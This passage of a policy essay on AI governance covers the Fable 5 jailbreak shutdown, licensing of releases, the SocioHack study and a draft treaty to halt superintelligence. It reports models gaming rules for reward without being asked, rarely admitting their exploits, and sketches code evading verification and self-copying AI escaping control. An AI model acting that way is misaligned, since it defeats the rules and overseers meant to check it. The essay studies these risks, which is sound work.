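The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an American order could not have shut down. If so, the shutdown did not stop anyone from getting this ability.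 Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The jailbreak may not have been the real reason for the shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

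Anthropic partly accepts the argument that someone will always find a way around restrictions. It suspects that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and expects someone to eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But it denies that one successful jailbreak is enough to defeat the restrictions. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to find, and watches for them so that it can shut them down quickly. During the standoff, it trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Developers can make such repairs only while the model runs on computers they control.

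Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models.

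The order ended because the government withdrew it, and nobody is known to have got around it while it lasted. All users reached the models through a service that one company could turn off within hours, so the order was about as easy to enforce as a regulator could hope for.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

Later that month officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June by offering the model to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who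 they were. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

The limit lasted 12 days. When reporters wrote on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

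Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had argued for this description in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that after the government shut down Anthropic's models, its "requests" to other companies carried an implicit threat. The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited release, so its cooperation began before the order against Anthropic. The threat could still explain why OpenAI accepted a delay it publicly disliked.

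Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not determine which models it covers, who is allowed to see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping the criteria secret prevents developers from designing models to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with its chips, but it also leaves developers that want to comply unable to plan for that limit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June shutdown as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

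Several critics want the government to have clearer powers over releases rather than none. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials who shut down a public model should have to send Congress, within 48 hours, a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The shutdown order would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

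China already requires every AI service open to the public to pass a security assessment before release, and developers there had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The reviews also screen for political content, so they are weak evidence of how strictly China checks for dangerous abilities. But they suggest that a government can require approval without stopping its industry from advancing.

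### The control on model weights

The June order restricted the use of models whose weights never left the computers that Anthropic used. The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted weights that anyone could already download.

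Weights warranted stricter treatment than access to a hosted model. A foreign government that holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security explains. A user of a hosted model can do none of this directly, and the company can close the user's account.

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, so its control on model weights was never tested. The control remained in the regulations until the formal repeal in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Because thieves would not apply for an export licence, the requirement would have done little to stop them in any case.

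### What a government can do about published weights

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in a few hours. If it had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the model, because anyone with a copy could have kept running and sharing it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The encryption rulings could also be an obstacle to an American ban on publishing weights.

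The American framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate. The government therefore most closely supervises the releases that are easiest to reverse.

The day after the June shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that no government could cut off its users. The model must have been trained before the shutdown, which can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly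 all of that growth must have come before June, but it means that customers who lose an American model can switch to a Chinese one. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable interruption will push more of them to do so.

The further open models lag behind, the longer a release control can keep an ability out of general circulation. In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities. If that holds for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anyone will be able to download an equally capable one around the turn of the year. The 19-day shutdown lasted about a tenth of that lag. Withholding a model can lengthen the lag a little, because competitors can't distil a model they can't use, but it doesn't stop their own research.

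Developers of open models can also choose to make them less dangerous. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. That is a real sacrifice for a company competing on test scores, but the model anyone can now download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, often cheaply, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes.

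### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she points out that the first developer to reach a new ability spends a great deal on it, but the cost then falls quickly. A government that wanted to keep the ability rare would have to watch more and more people, with increasingly intrusive methods. The fall in cost still takes time, however. Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues that governments should use it to build defences.

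On this view, the weak claim, that restrictions only cause delay, doesn't count against them. The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses in important software each month. About 94% of the weaknesses would remain after 19 days, 53% after six months and 28% after a year. If they fixed a fifth each month, 26% would remain after six months, so doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the delay. Real weaknesses aren't equally easy to fix, and programmers keep adding new ones, but under any assumptions a delay has no value if nobody repairs anything during it.

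Some of this work has begun. In the June executive order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute the repairs. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Anthropic also helped defenders prepare by giving Mythos to selected organisations two months before it released Fable 5. The June shutdown set this work back because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for two weeks. A release control makes the best use of a buffer when it holds back the public version but lets defenders keep working.

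Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, should become central to managing AI risks. They consider it the most neglected defence. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change, so there should be time to reform the institutions that must cope. Such defences also work against models that people have stolen, downloaded or trained in secret, which release controls cannot reach.

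Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments invest too little in preparing for failure, partly because the benefits are spread across everyone while the costs fall on a few. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance who will do what in an emergency.

A more serious difficulty is that some harms may leave no time to adapt. One critic of Kapoor and Narayanan agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but argues that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and make AI dangerous in many fields at once. The critic thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in reply that such measures have serious drawbacks, and that governments could do much to improve resilience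 without them but have been reluctant to invest in it.

That reply is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. The useful defences against such a virus are therefore those already in place, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stocks of protective masks. Bureaucracy also delays a hospital that needs to update its computers as much as a business that wants to adopt AI, but it does not delay a small group of attackers.

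The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the assumption that the pace will be manageable. The forecasting group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of the essay, and to become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule this out, and their new research organisation plans to study it. If the forecasters are right, six months could bring more change than defenders can absorb, although the leading developers might also move much further ahead of the open-weight developers.

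## AI systems that find loopholes in regulations

Finding a loophole used to take skilled people, such as the Nvidia engineers who designed the A800 chip to fall outside a US export rule. AI systems can now do part of this work. If they make it much faster and cheaper, that strengthens the premise that people will always find a way around restrictions, unless the people who write the rules use the same systems.

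In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier compared the tax code to software. It takes a year's finances as input and produces the amount owed, and it contains errors, which tax lawyers look for so their clients can use them. Schneier expected AI to find loopholes too, probably starting in finance, where the rules are most exact. He thought vaguer rules would be safer for a while, because someone would first have to translate them into a form a computer could process. Language models have since removed much of that protection, because they work directly from legal text.

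### The SocioHack experiment

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes without anyone asking it to. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. They based 32 of these on real rules, on subjects from insider trading to airline tickets. They removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and kept those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted with the help of an AI model. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

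The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its instructions set out the rules, its role and the scoring system, and told it to aim for a high score. In the airline setting, for example, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Training then ran in rounds:

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each plan involves and calculates a score from a fixed description of their consequences, which the first model never sees.
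3. Plans that break the current rules earn no reward. The others earn more the better they score, with a bonus for beating the previous record, and training makes plans like the best ones more likely.
4. For each successful exploit, an AI model writes a patch, a new rule meant to close the loophole, and the next round begins with the patches added.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans per setting, the researchers compared the plans with the answer key. In the settings based on real rules, the model had exploited the gaps behind 61.25% of the historical amendments (recall). Of the model's plans, 90.85% matched at least one amendment (precision). The researchers also tried three ways of getting 60 plans from the same model without training it.

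| Method | Precision, real rules | Recall, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 plans at once | 84% | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompts that include new patches | 79% | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 79% | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Training therefore accounts for only part of the 61%. The untrained model matched 54% of the real amendments just by writing 60 plans at once, and in the invented worlds it did better than the trained one. Most of the ability was already in the model, so someone looking for loopholes may not need to train anything. Other models can find loopholes too. Liu and colleagues trained four other open-weight models in the same way, one with only 4 billion weights, and they matched 46 to 52% of the amendments.

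After the researchers removed near-duplicates, plans that matched nothing in the answer key made up 12.8% of the plans for real rules and about a third of those in the other settings. The researchers count these as new strategies, but a plan can also fail to match because it wouldn't work. An AI judge rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans on a scale from 1 to 4, giving an average of 2.8 for real rules and 1.9 in the invented worlds.

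### Patches, penalties and refusals

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real settings to see whether patching would eventually use up the loopholes. The model kept finding more, from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in the airline setting. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned a visible feature of a plan but not its underlying mechanism, so later plans used the same mechanism in wording that fitted the new rule.

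But the results suggest that patching made the loopholes much less useful. The highest scores came in the first few rounds in two settings and by about the halfway point in the rest. In the last round, the pass rate for new plans was zero in four of the five settings. Patching also made the rulebook much longer, with up to 58 patches that honest people would have to read and obey too.

Heavier penalties did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. When the researchers multiplied the points lost for outcomes such as a suspended account by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. This is not very surprising, since a penalty for breaking a rule has less effect on someone who has found a way around it without breaking it.

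The model often refused when the researchers told it outright to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when they asked for a high score, but its plans still exploited loopholes. When they asked the trained model to review its own exploits, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A company could therefore train an AI agent to raise profits and end up exploiting loopholes that nobody there had asked it to find. That would complicate any purpose-based rule that depends on intent, and courts might have to judge an arrangement by its effects instead.

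### From the simulation to real law

AI models both ran the simulated world and judged the results, so the researchers had people check them. The AI judge agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments. People also accepted about 90% of the simulator's decisions about which actions a plan involved. To test whether the model had merely learned what scored well in the simulator, the researchers showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

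These checks show that the simulation mostly worked as designed. They don't show that a plan would succeed in practice, where a tax office can challenge an arrangement and a judge can reject it as a sham. On the other hand, the simulated regulator closed each loophole as soon as the model used it, which no real legislature does.

The model's training data may also have included discussion of the old loopholes. In the airline setting, one of the model's plans matched nine of the ten amendments, but travellers have discussed most of those tricks online for years. In a setting about drug patents, the model's discoveries led to patches in roughly the order of the real reforms. The first resembled a 2003 law, the next ones a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones bills that Congress has not passed. That could reflect skill or a long public debate in the training data. The invented worlds are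 a better test because nobody had written about them. The trained model still matched half of the planted loopholes there, although the researchers had made sure that those loopholes could be found.

Real tax law provides better evidence that AI can find new loopholes. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme collected 36 American tax schemes, mostly from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable scheme in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes did not appear in any court decision or tax document that the researchers could find.

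Models were much worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work, and three stronger models from 2025 still classified between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered schemes as potentially viable. AI has improved a lot since then, but at that stage a lawyer had to check everything. Preparing and verifying each scheme took an expert at least nine hours, in a field where many charge over $1,000 an hour. A company that hopes to save millions can easily pay that, but a tax agency would find it much harder to pay for checks on thousands of possible schemes.

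### Why evaders may gain first

Law usually moves more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. AI could make it worse by speeding up the search for loopholes without speeding up the work of closing them. Suppose people find one loophole in a set of rules each year, and legislators take a year to close each one. On average, one loophole is open at any time. If AI raises the number found to ten a year, ten will be open. To get back to one, legislators would have to close each loophole in about five weeks, or catch nine in ten before the rules become law.

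Governments sometimes close loopholes within weeks. Britain closed its cloning loophole in three weeks, and in December 2017 the IRS took only days to limit a scheme for prepaying property taxes before a new cap began. But American officials took 13 months to restrict the A800 and H800 chips. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts software companies, which can fix a flaw in days, with countries, which take years to amend their tax codes while lobbyists press them not to. He is confident that major investment banks are already secretly using AI to search tax codes for loopholes, though he offers no evidence.

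The low cost of AI matters as much as its speed. Many rules work partly because only rich companies can afford lawyers to find loopholes in them. If a cheap model can find those loopholes, regulators will face many small evaders they could previously ignore. Evaders also know more about regulators than regulators know about them, because governments publish their laws while companies plan in private.

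A further problem for AI laws is that the developers they regulate can use their newest models before anyone outside the company. Those models may be able to give the developers legal advice that an ordinary firm would have to pay for.

### How regulators can use their control over the rules

Regulators have one large advantage: they decide what the rules are and when they take effect. They can spend months using AI to look for gaps in a draft before evaders know its final wording. Liu and colleagues propose using their method this way, with human experts checking the results. If such a test caught 61% of the gaps, as in SocioHack, about four would remain in the example with ten gaps. Evaders might also struggle to find those four with a similar model, but not necessarily with a better one.

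This is a reason to give regulators early access to the strongest models. The voluntary 30-day access in President Trump's June 2026 order serves a different purpose and would leave very little time to test and rewrite a complicated law.

Licensing makes loopholes harder to exploit. Under most laws, a company that finds a gap can go ahead. If the law forbids an activity unless officials approve it, the company must first describe its plan to them, and they can refuse. But licensing also slows down honest companies, and officials can apply a poor test, as Britain's Board of Trade did with machinery.

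Governments can reduce the advantage evaders get from secrecy by making them disclose their methods. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters of certain tax-avoidance schemes to report the schemes to the tax authority.

Broad standards, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, leave fewer loopholes, but courts have to apply them case by case. If AI lets thousands of companies produce plausible legal arguments, the courts could fall far behind while the disputed activity continues. A specialist tribunal with its own AI tools might keep up, though people would have to trust its decisions.

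Schneier expects defenders to win eventually, after a dangerous period in which AI searches for loopholes in old laws that nobody has tested this way. The comparison with software only partly supports this, because a software company usually wants to fix its product, while some legislators want a loophole to stay open. Schneier cites the American tax break on carried interest, a form of pay for investment managers, which has survived several administrations' attempts to close it. Better detection wouldn't help close that loophole, because it is already well known.

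### Legislatures that check drafts with AI

Estonia has gone furthest in public, after an expensive mistake. In December 2025, its parliament amended the gambling tax with text that mentioned games of skill but left out games of chance. Online casinos therefore owed no tax on games of chance for 2026, at a cost of about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff and the president's office had all missed the error.

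Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, gave the law and its amendments to Claude and Gemini, and both immediately found the problem (ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*). Ilves already knew there was a mistake, so this was an easier test than checking a bill that may contain none. He then spent a few hours building a tool that checks every draft bill on the parliament's website. The prime minister urged parliament to adopt such tools, and officials told Ilves they had used his to correct other drafts, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Parliament approved a repair to the gambling tax in February 2026, about two months after the mistake (SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole*).

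The tool looks for contradictions, broken references and ambiguous wording. Ilves says that some of its most serious warnings are pedantic, and that the first version read only the draft bill and not the existing laws it would join. That version would miss the many loopholes that come from the way several laws interact. Italy's Chamber of Deputies is backing tools that compare bills with existing law, but these are still prototypes and nobody has measured their effect, according to Apolitical.

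Neither project trains a model to look for loopholes in a draft the way a determined evader would. The closest equivalent may be at the IRS, whose researchers have received all 36 tax schemes from Blair-Stanek and colleagues. The public can see only five, because the other 31 could also help people avoid tax.

Governments' own use of AI could also create more loopholes. Stokel-Walker reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini to help draft the text that supports new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that officials may give up too much quality for speed, and that errors in AI-written drafts are not always obvious.

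## The proposal for an international halt to superintelligence

Export controls make chips scarcer in China, and the laws on training compute require developers to test and report on large models. Neither stops a company with enough chips from building more capable models. The most detailed plan for stopping everyone is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. It sets out a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each.

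Those proposing the halt expect superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control and probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give such a system goals that people would find acceptable. They think even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt, which might last for decades. They say the halt would have to be worldwide, because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only those two countries perhaps two years. They concede that governments don't yet want a treaty to halt development.

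### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. People could keep using existing models but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

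The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council. They would initially be its only members, and each would have a veto. In an emergency, the head of a technical body under the council could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This process would be much faster than the American restriction of Nvidia's A800 chip, which took 13 months.

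The wording leaves few loopholes. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft combines a broad purpose with precise numerical limits. It forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to develop it. Because of the approved list, a developer with a new method also has to ask permission before using it in a monitored run.

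### Gathering and tracking the chips

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

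A limit of this kind encourages people to build just below it, as Japan did with its torpedo boats. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also counts their memory, which makes it harder to train a large model on many small, scattered clusters.

Scher and colleagues think authorities could register sites with at least 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100. They don't expect authorities to register clusters of 16 until the second year, so by their estimate members would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters.

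Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. If they couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even between members, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

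### Limits on research

Better training methods would gradually make any limit on compute useless, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities.

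American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Some of these staff would lose their jobs under a halt. Governments faced a similar problem with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, and set up an international centre that paid them to do peaceful research.

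### Inspection and enforcement

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The council acts only by consensus, which seriously weakens this procedure because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused government no such veto. If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have its own intelligence and the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. Its only other options would be to threaten China or leave the agreement.

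If sanctions and other pressure fail, the draft explicitly allows a member to sabotage a dangerous project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and other members promise not to retaliate. Members may also take these steps against countries that never joined. The acting government must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. The council reviews the attack only afterwards.

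A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear treaty. During that time it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking machines. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do this voluntarily. If it expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each of the two governments permanently disable the other's chips.

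### How inspectors would check what chips are doing

The draft lets people go on running existing models, so counting chips is not enough. Inspectors would also have to tell this permitted use apart from forbidden training, without seeing trade or military secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts to describe six methods, or layers, that governments could use to verify an agreement. Each could in principle be enough alone.

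| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it runs | Basic versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, to reveal undeclared work | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
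| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use, effectiveness unclear |

Under the sensor method, a data centre would declare every job it has run. Computers guarded by both governments would rerun a sample of those jobs and check that the results match. Power meters would be used to estimate the chips' total work, and any work beyond the declared jobs would suggest a hidden one. Researchers still have to learn how to detect code designed to evade the check, for example by appearing legitimate when only part of it is rerun.

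Until the technical layers work, governments would rely on the three personnel layers. If each had an even chance of missing a secret project, and they failed independently, only one project in eight would escape all three. But loyal, carefully chosen staff would be less likely to blow the whistle or reveal the project in an interview, so the true share would probably be higher.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, inspectors could stay at each site or fit slow cables between chips. Slow cables hinder training because it normally needs much faster connections than running a finished model, but they are already becoming less effective as developers learn to train over slow connections. As a last resort, inspectors could make sure the chips were switched off. This is easy to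 verify, but the owners would lose everything the chips earn.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft's limit is only 16 H100s, so even with all six layers in place, police and customs officers would still have to enforce it on the smallest clusters it covers.

### Hidden chips and secret research

Scher and colleagues are confident that intelligence agencies can find sites with 100,000 H100s and think they can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. A hidden site of that size would exceed the draft's limit in 12 days. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would need one in 660 of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

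Such a site would still fall well short of today's largest training runs. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the lowest of the common estimates, in three years the site could train a model that now takes about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The halt therefore depends at least as much on stopping research as on finding every chip.

Research is also harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project, but admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work unseen on a different approach to AI. A state can also hide the scale of even a very large project for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

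An honest government could also fail to convince its rivals, as Iraq did in 2003. Such a government might refuse to let foreigners into a secret military laboratory that did no forbidden research, and outsiders could not tell it from one that did.

### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, one of the draft's co-authors, lists 15 ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

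| Barnett's rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | better training methods; a new kind of AI, or large gains from running models longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; practical methods for training across scattered sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
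| Reversible | ways of fooling chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense. Knowledge and trained models spread by copying, so nobody can recall them. Governments that refuse inspections today can later accept them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did late in the Cold War.

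Barnett also counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. If such a model were destroyed, nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, but they have no similar physical check for deleted files. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions. Even if inspectors had a reliable log of the whole process, someone might have read the weights from a chip's electrical signals, which would be easier for the developer than for any thief.

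Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster able to run the model, for as long as they wanted the halt to last. If the model could spread by itself, their options would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and even these measures might fail.

The draft assumes that people can safely keep running existing models, which was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". If current models can already do much of the research needed to improve AI, a limit on training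 alone would come too late.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, after which a halt would be impossible. Barnett points out that researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or test reliably whether a model could begin improving AI by itself, and therefore recommends acting early. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping records of where chips go. It is a weaker argument for the full halt, because the warning that we may be about to pass the point of no return would have sounded equally reasonable in 2023 and may sound reasonable in 2040. This uncertainty also means that governments could agree to a halt after it had stopped being possible.

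### How long a halt might last

The draft's supporters believe that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, it could be fatal. This is the strictest form of one premise of the argument against restrictions. Their halt therefore has to meet a much higher standard than the nuclear treaty, which was useful even though several countries built bombs.

Four countries have built nuclear weapons in the 56 years since that treaty took effect, an average of one every 14 years. If breaches of an AI halt came at random at the same rate, the halt would have about a 70% chance of lasting five years without a breach and about a 12% chance of lasting thirty. For a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, breaches would have to be about 20 times rarer.

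The comparison could underestimate or overestimate how long a halt would last. Three of the four countries built their weapons without joining the nuclear treaty, whereas the draft allows force against countries that don't join. But a limit on compute may erode faster than a limit on uranium. Still, the calculation suggests that a halt of a few years is far more plausible than one of several decades. Scher and colleagues think even five years could reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough.

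The motive to cheat could matter more than any of this. A secret nuclear weapon protects a government from its enemies, but if superintelligence would kill whoever builds it, a government that cheated would gain no advantage. That would deter only leaders who believed it, so the greatest danger to a halt would come from leaders who thought the warnings were exaggerated or trusted their own scientists to keep control.

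### Yudkowsky and Soares on feasibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's campaign, argue that people who call a halt impossible haven't grasped the danger. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that American regulators already slow down drugs, housing and nuclear power, and that every state requires a licence to style hair. They think many of these rules do more harm than good, but see them as proof that governments can hold technology back.

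They also argue that a ban could be narrow. Chatbots would remain available, medical AI could continue under supervision, and most people would notice only that the models stopped improving. They say the way to stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer is to act soon.

The proposal's examples show that a government can slow an industry within its own borders. They are much weaker evidence that rival countries would restrain themselves, since a country gains no military advantage by letting hairdressers work without a licence. The argument for acting soon is stronger, because a halt can rely on monitoring data centres only as long as dangerous training requires them.

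### Bostrom and the price of surveillance

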